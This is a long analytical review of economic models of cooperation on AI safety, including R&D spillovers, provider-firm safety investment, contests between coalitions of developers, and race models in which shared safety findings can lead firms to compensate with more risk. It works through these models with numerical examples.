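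The two models differ in how large the gain is. With full sharing and a joint budget, the cost reduction is 8 in the first and 2.86 in the second. *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (2000) argues that the first model's validity is questionable at large spillover rates because it assumes increasing returns to joint research. Two firms that each spend 1 and share everything both cut their costs by 2, whereas a single laboratory that spends 2 cuts costs by only 1.41. That may be reasonable for two teams that look for different faults, but it's a strange assumption about research in general. The figures for rates of 0.8 and 1 in the first table are therefore probably too favourable to joint budgeting. The threshold is more reliable, since both models compare 1 + s with 2 − s and so put it at one half.

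*The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* lets a firm do joint research and its own research at the same time, as most real firms would, which neither of the previous two models allows. It finds that the two kinds reinforce each other, because information that partners share also improves the research each does alone. When two firms compete, joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, and the share grows with the spillover rate. If the same holds for AI safety, a developer that joined a common safety laboratory would have good reason to keep its own.

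### Which safety work fits the model

For AI safety, much depends on whether the spillover rate is above or below one half, but none of these models measures it. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's erratum suggests that generic, pre-competitive research spills over more than work on a specific product, that findings are easier to reuse when products are standardised, and that partners in an agreement learn more from each other than outsiders learn from them. A rate of 1 represents something like a merged laboratory. Trout adds that economists consistently find more spillovers from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other kinds. The rate might therefore well be above one half for a general method of detecting deception in language models, but it could easily be lower for a filter that a company has tuned to its own product and customers.

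For the model to apply, safety must also affect sales in some way. It does if accidents cost a developer money in proportion to use, through refunds, legal claims or staff who review complaints, or if safety attracts customers. When customers will pay 1 more for a safer unit, the firm's margin grows as much as if its unit cost had fallen by 1, so the algebra is unchanged. Yang's *Research Joint Ventures and Cartels in International Product R&D* applies the same arrangements to research that raises a product's quality rather than lowering its cost.

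Developers that set a joint safety budget are most likely to cut the work that customers can see and rivals can't easily copy. Protection against leaks of a corporate client's data is a plausible example. A developer that has it wins contracts from one that doesn't, and developers that agreed on a common level of protection would save the money they now spend competing for clients. Competition authorities worry about the same thing when firms agree not to compete on cleaner technology.

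*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that laboratories with a joint approach to safe design would still compete, since each would have an incentive to build on its own strengths. That may be right, but firms can keep competing and still do less research. At a spillover rate of 0.2, the firms in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model cut their research by 40% when they plan it together, even though they still compete for customers.

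A safety measure that protects only people who never buy the product, and whom the developer doesn't have to compensate, neither lowers the cost of a sale nor attracts a buyer. Firms in the model would therefore do nothing to prevent catastrophic harm to these outsiders. A joint budget wouldn't change this, because it adds only the other firm's interests. If a catastrophe would also harm the developers, each has some reason to prevent it, but not enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes laboratories that count only their own share of a common hazard while keeping the whole gain from moving faster.

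These models also differ from AI safety in two smaller ways. Research in them never makes the product slower or less capable, so they leave out the tradeoff between safety and performance. A lower cost per unit also leads firms to sell more. At a spillover rate of 0.8, the joint budget raises total sales by 19%, so the number of accidents falls by a smaller percentage than the risk of each sale.

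### When a shared provider does the safety work

Many companies that sell AI products pay for access to someone else's model instead of training their own. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider and several competing firms that build on its model. His example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Although the provider doesn't compete with the agencies, its safety work reaches all of them, much as a jointly funded safety laboratory's work would reach the developers that paid for it.

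The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give its model. It then bargains with each firm over an access fee. Each firm adds safety training of its own, which benefits only that firm, and finally chooses how much to sell. Only the firms pay for accidents, through fines and lost reputation. The provider still has a reason to invest, because firms will pay more for a safer model. For each unit a firm sells, the part of the accident cost that training can remove is

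b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the firm collects and n is the amount the provider collects. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data suits the firm's task, and the sum k + n^ρ is the firm's effective safety. The parameter b is the size of the penalty, and β measures how quickly more data helps.

Each firm has a target for that sum, and it supplies whatever the provider doesn't. Suppose the target is 100 and ρ is one half. If the provider collects 2,500 data points, they are worth 50 to the firm, which adds 50 of its own. If the provider collects 6,400, the firm adds only 20. At 14,400, the provider's data alone is worth 120, so the firm adds nothing and is safer than it would have chosen to be. The firm's own investment falls as the provider's rises, but the total never falls. The same one-for-one offset appears in the simplest model by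 Gordon and colleagues, and competition for customers doesn't change it.

Competition does affect the target. Tsoy compares the level that competing firms choose with the level that would maximise the combined profit of the firms and the provider, and finds that competing firms aim higher. A firm values a cut in its own unit cost more than the industry does, by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

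where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. The table works this out for two invented markets, with β equal to 1 and the competitive target in each market set to 100.

| Target for effective safety | Two firms, γ = 0.5 | Five firms, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | 100 | 100 |
| Maximum industry profit | 87 | 52 |
| Maximum industry profit plus customers' benefit | 115 | 92 |

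If the five firms could set their safety work together, they would cut the target by almost half. A firm's own training affects its rivals only by taking their customers, so firms setting a joint budget would see much of it as waste. The same reasoning explains d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's results at low spillover rates.

The last row implies that five firms with similar products do slightly too much safety work, but the measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, and the best level of safety work can then go up or down. It can go down because safer products sell more, which means more accidents of whatever kind training can't prevent. More competition doesn't always mean more safety either. Adding firms lowers the target, since each firm then sells less and gains less from a lower accident cost.

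The provider, however, may invest less than would maximise industry profit, because it bears the whole cost of its safety training and gets only part of the benefit back in fees. Suppose ρ is again one half, and the provider charges a flat subscription and can bargain for half of the surplus. It then invests only a quarter of the profit-maximising amount, as long as the firms are still adding training of their own. The firms would pay it to invest more if they bargained together, but each bargains separately.

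This shortfall doesn't necessarily make anyone less safe. As long as the firms add to the provider's safety work to reach their own target, more investment by the provider would only replace theirs, at a lower total cost. Effective safety rises only if the provider's work exceeds that target. A joint budget for the whole supply chain could therefore shift safety work from the firms to the provider and, where products are similar, lower the level they all aim for.

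Tsoy's model explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. It covers lesser errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, that become rarer at a predictable rate as training data grows. It also assumes that a lack of safety data costs firms fairly little, and that access to the AI model doesn't let one firm drive the others out of business. All the results are theoretical.

Rivalry between AI developers is mostly absent too. Tsoy argues in another appendix that having several providers would lower their fees without changing how much they invest in safety. But in that version, customers are matched with providers before the providers invest, so no provider can win customers by being safer. This leaves out the motive that makes the travel agencies exceed the industry's preferred level.

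### Minimum standards along the supply chain

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a similar chain, but with no competition between specialists. One developer works on a general-purpose model, then one specialist improves it further and adapts it, for instance for hospitals, and the two split the revenue. They focus on a minimum safety level that a regulator imposes on one or both firms.

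In the basic example, each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, which the developer and the specialist share equally, and each pays the square of what it contributes. Each contributes 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. If a regulator then requires a level of at least 0.4, safety falls to 0.4, even though the product already exceeded the requirement. The developer now knows that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.4 even if the developer contributes nothing. Contributing 0.25 would give the developer a payoff of 0.1875, while contributing nothing gives it half of 0.4, or 0.2, at no cost. It therefore stops contributing, and the specialist does only the minimum.

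Here the developer free rides on the other party's obligation. Laufer and colleagues prove that with quadratic costs there is always some weak rule of this kind that backfires, provided both parties would have invested in both safety and performance without it.

Minimum levels for both parties can do the opposite. Suppose the developer has to reach 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1. Each party then contributes 0.5, safety doubles, and each party's payoff from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Promises alone wouldn't achieve this, because once the developer had contributed 0.5, the specialist would gain by adding only 0.25. The developer would foresee this and not contribute 0.5 either. A binding rule commits both parties, so they get what a joint budget would give them if they could trust each other to keep to it.

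In Tsoy's model, minimum requirements don't backfire. A minimum that firms already meet changes nothing, and a stricter one never lowers investment, though it may lead firms to give up using the AI model or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. Bargaining can't be the whole explanation, since Laufer and colleagues let the two parties negotiate how to split the revenue and some weak rules still backfired.

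The payment terms probably matter more. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer takes a share of revenue, so the specialist alone pays to fill any safety gap the developer leaves. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates a fee out of what the firm has left after paying for its own safety work, so a provider that does less also earns less. Real providers of AI models usually charge by usage, and a provider with fixed prices would bear little of what its customers spend on extra safety. A weak standard that applied only to finished products could encourage such a provider to do less.

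## Models of contests between groups that cooperate internally

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin studied joint budgets that covered every competitor in the market. AI developers are more likely to form a coalition that leaves some competitors out, and those outsiders may form their own. Economists model such cases as contests, competitions where effort raises the chance of winning a prize and losers don't get their effort back. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* includes litigation, promotion tournaments, elections, wars and research races among its examples.

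A contest model needs a rule that turns effort into a chance of winning, which economists call a contest success function. In the most common one, a group's chance is its share of the total effort:

chance that group A wins = E_A / (E_A + E_B)

Here E_A and E_B are the two groups' efforts. A group that makes two-thirds of the total effort wins two times out of three. The formula can also describe a market that the groups divide in proportion to their efforts.

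### Two pairs of firms

Suppose four firms form two groups of two. Partners' efforts add up, each unit of effort costs 1, and every member of the winning group gains V. In *The collective action problem*, Cheikbossian (2012) solves a more general version, in which groups of any size compete for a prize that the winners divide equally.

If the partners don't cooperate, each firm weighs the cost of its effort against its own gain alone. One more unit of effort by group A raises its chance of winning by E_B/(E_A + E_B)², so a firm in group A stops adding effort when

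V · E_B / (E_A + E_B)² = 1

The firms in group B reason in the same way. The groups therefore make equal efforts, and each group spends V/4.

If the partners in group A set their efforts together, they count both members' gains, so 2V replaces V in their condition. Group B's condition stays the same. Together, the two conditions imply that group A spends 4V/9, twice group B's 2V/9. If both groups cooperate internally, 2V appears in both conditions and each group spends V/2. The table shows the results when V is 72.

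| | Effort, group A | Effort, group B | Payoff, each firm in A | Payoff, each firm in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group cooperates internally | 18 | 18 | 27 | 27 |
| Only group A does | 32 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Both groups do | 36 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| All four firms cooperate | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 36 | almost 36 |

When all four firms cooperate, their efforts fall towards zero. One group will win in any case, so the four firms' combined winnings are always 144 and effort only reduces what they keep. This agreement is fragile because, if nobody else made any effort, a firm could win the prize for its group by secretly making a tiny effort.

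Each group gains by cooperating internally, whatever the other does. Cooperating raises the payoff of each firm in group A from 27 to 32 if group B doesn't cooperate internally, and from 16 to 18 if it does. But when both groups cooperate internally, every firm gets 18, less than the 27 it would get if neither did. This differs from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, where a joint budget always raised profits.

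### Whether the prize rewards safety or speed

Cooperation within a group raises whatever kind of effort the contest rewards. In the first case, the prize goes to the safest developers, as when hospitals buy from whichever group does best in safety tests. Partners share all their safety work with each other and none with the other group. For comparison, the next table includes four separate firms competing for the same total winnings of 144.

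| | Own safety effort, each firm | Effective safety, each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate firms | 27 | 27 |
| Two groups that pool results | 9 | 18 |
| Two groups with joint budgets | 18 | 36 |
| One joint budget for all four firms | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If the partners only pool their results, each firm puts in less effort than it would alone, and effective safety falls by a third. If they also budget jointly, each firm's effort is still lower than it would be alone, but effective safety rises by a third. A joint budget for the whole industry again cuts the work that only takes customers from rivals. The firms would still do the safety work that pays for itself by preventing accidents, which the contest model leaves out.

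If the prize goes to whoever releases first, the same numbers measure effort put into speed. Two coalitions with joint budgets then put twice as much effort into speed as two coalitions that only pool their work. If they save some of the time by testing less, their systems become less safe. In this case an industry-wide agreement would be best for safety, because it would end the race.

A coalition's effect therefore depends on what its members plan together. Developers that plan safety research jointly but set their own release dates are cooperating in a contest over safety but not in one over speed. Joint safety work can also help members in a race, however, as when a shared set of tests takes a month off each member's preparation for release. Members could use that month for more testing or release a month sooner, and whether the public gains depends on which they choose.

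### Whether cooperation can last

In a single contest, nothing stops a partner from breaking a joint budget. If the contest repeats, each partner can threaten to stop cooperating, and Cheikbossian asks how patient firms must be for this threat to work.

In the simplest arrangement, called a trigger strategy, a group cooperates until its total effort falls short, and then never cooperates again. Suppose both pairs of firms are cooperating internally, so that every firm spends 18 and earns 18 in each round. If one firm spends nothing, its group's total falls to its partner's 18, against the other group's 36. The group then wins only a third of the time, but the firm earns 24 because it has no costs. From the next round on, its group no longer cooperates while the other group still does, so the firm earns 16 per round.

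Cheating therefore gains a firm 6 immediately and costs it 2 in every later round. It isn't worthwhile if the firm's discount factor, the value it places on next round's money relative to this round's, is at least 0.75. More patient firms have higher discount factors. A pair whose rivals don't cooperate with each other can sustain cooperation with a discount factor of only about 0.45, because its members save less by cheating and lose more when cooperation ends.

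Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups pursue their interests less effectively than small ones, because each member notices less effect from its own contribution and so free rides more. Models of a single contest support this when the winners divide a fixed prize. If a group of four competes against a group of two and neither cooperates internally, the group of four wins only a third of the time. If every member of the winning group instead gains V regardless of the group's size, size makes no difference and each group spends V/4.

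In repeated contests, Cheikbossian finds that cooperation is easier to sustain in larger groups. When both groups cooperate internally, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation falls from 0.75 in a group of two to about 0.67 in a group of four, and approaches 0.5 in very large groups. Members of a large group are more tempted to cheat because the others still do most of the work. But if cooperation ends, they free ride so much that an organised rival takes most of the prize, and the fear of this outweighs the temptation to cheat.

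Cheikbossian also studies a harsher threat, which he calls a double-edge trigger strategy. If someone in the cooperating group cheats, that group stops cooperating and the rival group starts. Suppose a group of eight competes against a group of four, and only one of them cooperates. With ordinary triggers, sustaining cooperation requires a discount factor of at least about 0.29 in the group of eight and 0.27 in the group of four. The harsher threat would lower the larger group's minimum to 0.20, but only if its members believe that the smaller group would start cooperating, which requires 0.27. The minimum is therefore about 0.27 for either group. Cheikbossian concludes from such results that larger groups can be as effective as smaller ones.

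This is a weaker answer to Olson than it may sound. Most of the proofs need at least four members in each group, and the double-edge strategy helps the larger group only when the sizes aren't too different. One of Cheikbossian's real examples may even favour Olson. Consumers far outnumber farmers, but he notes that the main European farm lobby has a secretariat of 45 to 50 people, while the largest consumer lobby has 10 to 15 in Brussels.

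Permanent punishment is also hard to believe in, because after one member cheats, all of them would do better to forgive it and start again. *Group Cooperation against an Incumbent* (Cheikbossian, 2019) finds that when members can renegotiate in this way, size has the opposite effect, and members of larger groups have to be more patient to sustain cooperation. Even very large groups can still cooperate. A coalition of AI developers that meet regularly would probably renegotiate, so a small coalition may be more stable than the trigger-strategy model predicts.

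Competition with a rival group can also lead partners to cooperate without any threats. *The dynamics of within-group and between-group interaction* (Hausken, 1995) models contests in which members' work also benefits their own group directly. Suppose a piece of work costs a firm 10 and produces a benefit of 16, which it shares equally with its partner. Neither firm would do the work for its share of 8 alone. But suppose two such pairs also compete for a prize, which they divide in proportion to each pair's work, and partners split their pair's share equally. All four firms are then willing to work once the prize is worth more than 24. Larger groups are at a disadvantage in this model. If a pair competes with a group of four that splits the same 16 four ways, members of the pair keep working if the prize exceeds 30, while members of the larger group need a prize above 360.

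Partners may be able to raise total investment without a joint budget, by sharing information. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2026), in *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, model contests in which only the effort of each group's best member counts. A firm tends to hold back when it doesn't know whether a partner that values winning more has joined, because it hopes one has. If members learn who else in their group has entered and how much each values winning, the member that values it most knows the group is relying on its effort. Total investment then rises, even though the other members contribute nothing. In contests between individuals, by contrast, telling contestants about each other always lowers total investment.

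### Rules for dividing the prize

A group can also strengthen its members' incentives by how it divides a prize. Nitzan (1991), in *Collective Rent Dissipation*, studied how the division rule affects effort. Later work took from him a rule under which a group divides part of the prize equally and the rest in proportion to each member's effort.

In the example, the winning pair has 144 to divide. If both pairs use the same rule, and a is the fraction they divide by effort, each firm spends

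9 · (1 + 2a)

When the partners divide everything equally, each spends 9, as in the groups that pool results. When they divide half by effort and half equally, each spends 18, which is what a joint budget would require. This half-and-half rule can therefore replace an agreement about budgets. When they divide everything by effort, each spends 27, as much as each of four separate firms would, because partners compete as hard with each other as with the other group. Each firm's payoff is then 9, compared with 18 under the half-and-half rule.

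Groups may still choose the more wasteful rule. *Endogenous sharing rules in collective-group rent-seeking* finds that two groups of the same size will each divide the whole prize among their members by effort. Nitzan and Ueda (2010), in *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, assume instead that groups can't see each other's rules, so neither can use its rule to influence the other. If the prize is money, each group then divides a fraction of it by effort, equal to the group's chance of losing. Two equal groups would each choose one half, while a group with a two-thirds chance of winning would choose one third. The weaker group gives its members stronger incentives to make up for its disadvantage.

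Nitzan and Ueda point out that the prize in a research contest is often part money and part reputation. Members can divide the money as they like, but all of them enjoy the reputation. When the prize is mixed and each group chooses its own rules for dividing the money, they find that a larger group always has a better chance of winning than a smaller one with the same costs, the reverse of Olson's prediction.

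AI developers that collaborate on safety may have little money to divide, but they could reward effort in other ways, such as votes in a standards body or earlier access to shared findings. Access is a poor reward because, although it gives each member a reason to contribute more, it also keeps findings from members that contribute little, which may be the ones that most need them. Members' own safety effort could rise while the effective safety of the weakest member falls.

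### The alliance puzzle

In the models so far, members of the winning group don't fight each other over the prize, but allies in real contests often do. *Olson VS. Coase* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2003) studies three contestants, two of whom can join forces against the third and then compete with each other if they win. Its examples include revolutions, whose winners usually fall out, and two firms that combine their research to beat a competitor to a patent and then sell rival products.

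In the model, the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. The table compares the two possibilities for three equally strong contestants competing for a prize worth 100.

| | Three separate contestants | Two allies against an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Allies' combined chance of beating the outsider | 67% | 46% |
| Expected payoff, each ally | 22 | 15 |
| Expected payoff, outsider | 22 | 41 |

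Each ally makes less than half the effort against the outsider that it would have made alone, because it can free ride on its partner and because victory is worth only 37.5 to it. Victory is worth so little because the allies must then put effort into a second contest that only one of them can win. The outsider makes slightly more effort than before and gains the most.

Esteban and Sákovics also vary the contestants' strengths, and find no case in which two contestants both gain by allying. The theory predicts that allies lose, yet people often form alliances, a contradiction called the alliance puzzle. *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances*, by Konrad, attributes the predicted loss to a free-rider problem and a hold-up problem, in which members invest less because they expect to lose part of the return to their partners later.

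Economists have suggested several reasons why alliances form despite free riding. Garfinkel (2002) argues that free riding can be an advantage because it makes the whole conflict less costly, and that under reasonable conditions this saving alone keeps alliances stable. Konrad and Kovenock show in *The Alliance Formation Puzzle and Capacity Constraints* that alliances can make sense when members' budgets are neither very large nor very small. In Niou and Zeigler's model, from *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, allies that distrust each other commit more resources in advance and free ride less. *Brothers in Arms* reports that allies in experiments also free ride far less than the theory predicts.

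AI developers that collaborate usually remain competitors for the same customers, so they would likely face the second contest. If they joined forces to win customers from an outsider by being safer, each would do less safety work because it would expect to compete with its partner for those customers afterwards. In a contest over speed, the same expectation would make the allies race less hard. If an alliance against outsiders is not worthwhile, developers that collaborate on safety probably expect some other benefit, such as lower costs or fewer accidents.

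### A coalition of laboratories facing outsiders

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a common standards authority. If customers came to prefer developers that met its standards, the three would be in a contest with outsiders. Every member would enjoy the full benefit of that preference, so this resembles the case in which each member of the winning group gains V. Cheikbossian's 2019 model covers such a group competing against a single outsider. The next table applies it with V equal to 72 for every developer, including the outsider. If members share all their safety work with each other, each member's effective safety equals the coalition's total effort.

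| | Own effort, each member | Total effort, coalition | Effort, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members, separate budgets | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Two members, joint budget | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Three members, joint budget | 13.5 | 40.5 | 13.5 |
| Four members, joint budget | 11.5 | 46.1 | 11.5 |

As a coalition with a joint budget grows, each member does less safety work but is safer. The outsider's effort also falls, from 18 to 11.5, because its chance of catching up shrinks, and it has no partners whose work would compensate. This makes the public less safe wherever the weakest-link rule applies.

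An outsider that is ahead increases its effort when coalition members start budgeting jointly. Suppose the outsider values winning four times as much as each of two coalition members does. With separate budgets, the coalition spends about 12 and the outsider 46. With a joint budget, the coalition spends 32 and the outsider 64. In general, a contestant responds to a stronger challenge by doing more if it is ahead and less if it is behind, so safety efforts are strategic complements for a leading outsider and strategic substitutes for a trailing one. If the contest rewards speed, a coalition of trailing developers that plan their releases together could make the leader race harder.

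Several assumptions of these models fit AI poorly. In the models, a coalition gains only by being ahead of the outsider, so its members would keep safety findings secret to avoid helping the outsider. The models leave out the shared reputation that gives real developers a reason to publish. They also have a single kind of effort, whereas developers compete on safety, speed, capability and price at once. A real coalition could therefore win customers through safety and spend part of the proceeds on speed.

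The groups in the models are also more clearly separated than those in the AI industry. Cheikbossian's 2012 paper assumes that nobody can change groups. AI developers can join or leave a coalition, and can work with one competitor on testing and another on standards.

Trigger strategies require members to observe their group's total effort exactly, which AI developers may not be able to do, because even one company's safety effort is hard to measure. A member that mistook a bad year for cheating would end the cooperation needlessly. The threat to stop cooperating also wouldn't deter cheating that members couldn't detect.

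Finally, cooperation in these models depends on the contest going on indefinitely. Suppose a developer values next year's profits at 95% of this year's, but thinks there is a 30% chance that one company will take a decisive lead before then and end the contest. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. That is below the 0.75 needed to sustain cooperation within two rival pairs, though it would be enough for a pair facing a single outsider of equal strength. The models also assume that somebody always collects the prize, but a disaster during an AI race could leave nothing to collect.

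## Models of AI races in which safety knowledge is shared

In models of AI races, a system can cause a disaster that harms every competitor, and developers usually have to give up some speed or capability to make a system safer. A firm that receives a rival's safety findings can therefore build the system it had planned at a lower risk, or build a more capable one at the original risk. The firms in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model do not face this choice.

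Few of these models include collaboration, but several cover the case where safety becomes easier for every firm at once, as it would if firms pooled their safety results.

### Scores, precautions and enmity

The basic model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

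A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its precautions slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to the team. The cost is that the team's own victory, which happens 1/n of the time, becomes more dangerous by the size of the cut. Gain and cost balance when

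s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

provided that this is below 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose precautions of 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. But if enmity is only 0.5, two teams choose complete safety.

Teams in this model don't share safety knowledge. Armstrong and his co-authors mention sharing discoveries only as one way to build trust and so reduce enmity. If sharing lowered enmity (e) from 1 to 0.8, two teams would raise their precautions from 0.5 to 0.625, and the chance of disaster would fall to 37.5%. Each team's own safety effort would rise, and so would its effective safety.

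A small extension, which is not in their paper, shows how the shared knowledge itself might affect safety. Suppose both teams receive a fix that adds 0.2 to the winner's chance of success and slows neither team down. Gain and cost now balance when the total, s + 0.2, equals 0.5, so each team cuts its own precautions, s, to 0.3. The chance of disaster stays at 50%. Both teams get faster by the same amount, so neither gains an advantage.

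Suppose instead that the teams share a method that reduces the speed lost to each precaution by a fifth. Skipping precautions then gives a team less of a lead. Each team gives up as much speed as before, but its level of precaution rises to 0.625, and the chance of disaster falls to 37.5%. In this race, sharing therefore improves safety more if it reduces what a team gains by skipping a precaution than if it gives every team some protection without slowing it down.

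### When a breakthrough reaches every firm

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) begins with a puzzling scenario. Researchers find a way to align many AI systems, or make them act according to human values, with a fairly small loss of performance. They tell every relevant company and government about it, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

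Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains the puzzle with a curve that shows the highest performance a firm can reach at each level of safety. A firm that accepts more risk gets a more capable system if it avoids a disaster, much as an investor who accepts more risk can expect a higher return. Each firm chooses a point on the curve by weighing the risk of disaster against its chance of beating its rivals.

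The breakthrough shifts the trade-off curve between safety and performance, so a system with the same performance is now safer. Risk would fall if the firms kept their plans. But the firms also give up less safety than before for each gain in performance, so they move along the new curve towards riskier systems to outcompete each other. In the model, this risk compensation can cancel the whole safety benefit.

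Firms can't keep trading safety improvements for performance forever, because at some level of performance further gains become prohibitively expensive. In Trager and his co-authors' model, this level is the performance boundary. A firm already at the boundary has no reason to take more risk when safety improves, so the improvement makes its system safer. Small safety breakthroughs may therefore not reduce risk, but a large enough one takes firms to the boundary, and any safety improvement beyond that point reduces risk.

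In this model, the breakthrough reaches every developer without anyone deciding to share it, so the model covers the effect of shared knowledge but not the reasons for sharing it. Risk compensation can occur without a firm cutting its safety budget. A developer could keep its whole safety team, adopt a rival's findings, and release a more capable AI system whose added danger offsets the safety gain, and an observer who tracked only safety spending would see no change.

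### If risk equals k times speed

Suppose a firm's risk of disaster is k times its speed, and sharing safety findings cuts k from 0.10 to 0.05. If the firm keeps its speed at 3, its risk falls from 30% to 15%. If it speeds up to 5, its risk is 25%, still below the original 30%. At a speed of 6, the risk is back to 30%, and at 8 it is 40%. Sharing therefore lowers the firm's risk only if its speed less than doubles.

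Whether speed doubles depends on what limited the firm's speed before. In the next example, a firm that avoids a disaster earns an amount equal to its speed, which cannot exceed 8. The table compares a firm that would lose 4 on top of its earnings in a disaster, one that would lose only its earnings, and one that ignores the danger.

| | k = 0.10 | k = 0.05 | k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also loses 4 in a disaster | speed 3, risk 30% | speed 8, risk 40% | speed 8, risk 16% |
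| Loses only its earnings | speed 5, risk 50% | speed 8, risk 40% | speed 8, risk 16% |
| Ignores the danger | speed 8, risk 80% | speed 8, risk 40% | speed 8, risk 16% |

Halving k, the danger of each unit of speed, makes the most careful firm more dangerous and the most reckless one much safer. The careful firm was slow because it had something to lose. Halving k halves the expected loss from each unit of speed, so the firm speeds up enough to outweigh the safety gain. The reckless firm was already going as fast as it could, so it cannot speed up in response. Modeling Cooperation similarly concludes from the full model that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, while small improvements risk encouraging somewhat careful companies to become more reckless.

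The careful firm's rise from 30% to 40% may be unrealistic, since Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that a safety improvement would increase total risk. In their model, this requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for choosing the winner. Partial compensation arises much more easily. It can occur without rivals, as in the table, but competition, harms to outsiders and a lack of regulation often make it worse.

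The effect of shared safety work on AI developers depends on how many of them hold back systems they could already release. A company that always ships the most capable model it can train is close to its performance boundary, so shared safety work should make it safer. A company that delays a model until it passes certain tests is further from the boundary and may respond to better safeguards by releasing sooner. The boundary can also move if a safety improvement encourages researchers to develop more powerful technology. Modeling Cooperation concedes that the model ignores this possibility, and expects some compensation in that case, but probably less than when firms are far from the boundary.

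### Hostile rivals and rivals that are far behind

When a developer has only a few versions of a system to choose from, shared safety knowledge can cause a sudden increase in risk. Suppose a developer has a cautious version with a 2% risk of disaster and a powerful version with a 20% risk, and will release the powerful one only if its risk is below 10%. If a shared finding cuts the powerful version's risk from 20% to 9%, the developer switches to it, and the actual risk rises from 2% to 9%. If the finding had cut the powerful version's risk to 1%, switching would have lowered the actual risk from 2% to 1%.

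In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model this kind of choice with two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. They find that when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making those technologies safer. In the invented example, a more hostile developer, willing to accept a 25% risk to beat its rival, would already be using the powerful version. The same safety finding would then cut its risk from 20% to 9%. Hostility is still dangerous, but sharing safety knowledge encourages less additional risk-taking when rivals are already reckless.

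The gap between the rivals also matters, and its effect depends on how hostile they are. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is closer to the leader, it cuts corners to try to gain an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete without cutting corners.

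Stafford and his co-authors model states rather than companies, and their states don't collaborate. Applied to AI developers, the results suggest that sharing safety findings could either reduce or increase risk by changing the gap between rivals. Findings that helped a desperate but capable laggard catch up might stop it from rushing out a system it didn't understand. The same help could lead a laggard that had been content to wait to release another risky system. Most companies would probably rather see a competitor succeed than suffer a catastrophe themselves, which puts them nearer the moderate case. A developer that expected a rival to misuse advanced AI might not share that preference.

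### Safety budgets and the price of computing power

None of these race models gives a firm a safety budget in the ordinary sense. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each firm buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the firms' performance. Its safety, s, is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so that 9 means a 10% chance of one:

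s = A · (safety computing)^α / (performance)^θ

performance = B · (performance computing)^β

A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β measure how quickly more computing power helps. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. In the main version, any firm can cause the disaster, and all firms suffer from it.

A firm in this model can spend more on safety and become less safe. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, θ is 2, and computing power gets so cheap that a firm doubles both of its budgets. The extra safety computing multiplies s by 1.41. But performance also rises by a factor of 1.41, and because θ is 2, this divides s by 2. The odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29%. Jensen and colleagues find that when two firms are identical, a higher price for computing power makes them safer exactly when θ is greater than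 α/β, because larger budgets then add more risk through performance than they remove through safety spending.

The model does not include collaboration, but shared findings would plausibly make each unit of safety computing more productive, which means a higher A for every firm. The table shows the solutions to Jensen and colleagues' equations for two identical firms before and after sharing doubles A, with α and β at 0.5, θ at 1, and each firm's loss from a disaster equal to half the value of the prize.

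| | Before sharing | After sharing, same budgets | After sharing, firms adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety computing, each firm | 100 | 100 | 74 |
| Performance computing, each firm | 100 | 100 | 129 |
| Chance that either firm causes a disaster | 19% | 10% | 13% |

Each firm cuts its own safety effort by about a quarter and puts more into performance. This offsets about a third of the safety gain, but the firms are still safer than before. That share would differ with other parameter values, and nobody has measured these values for real developers.

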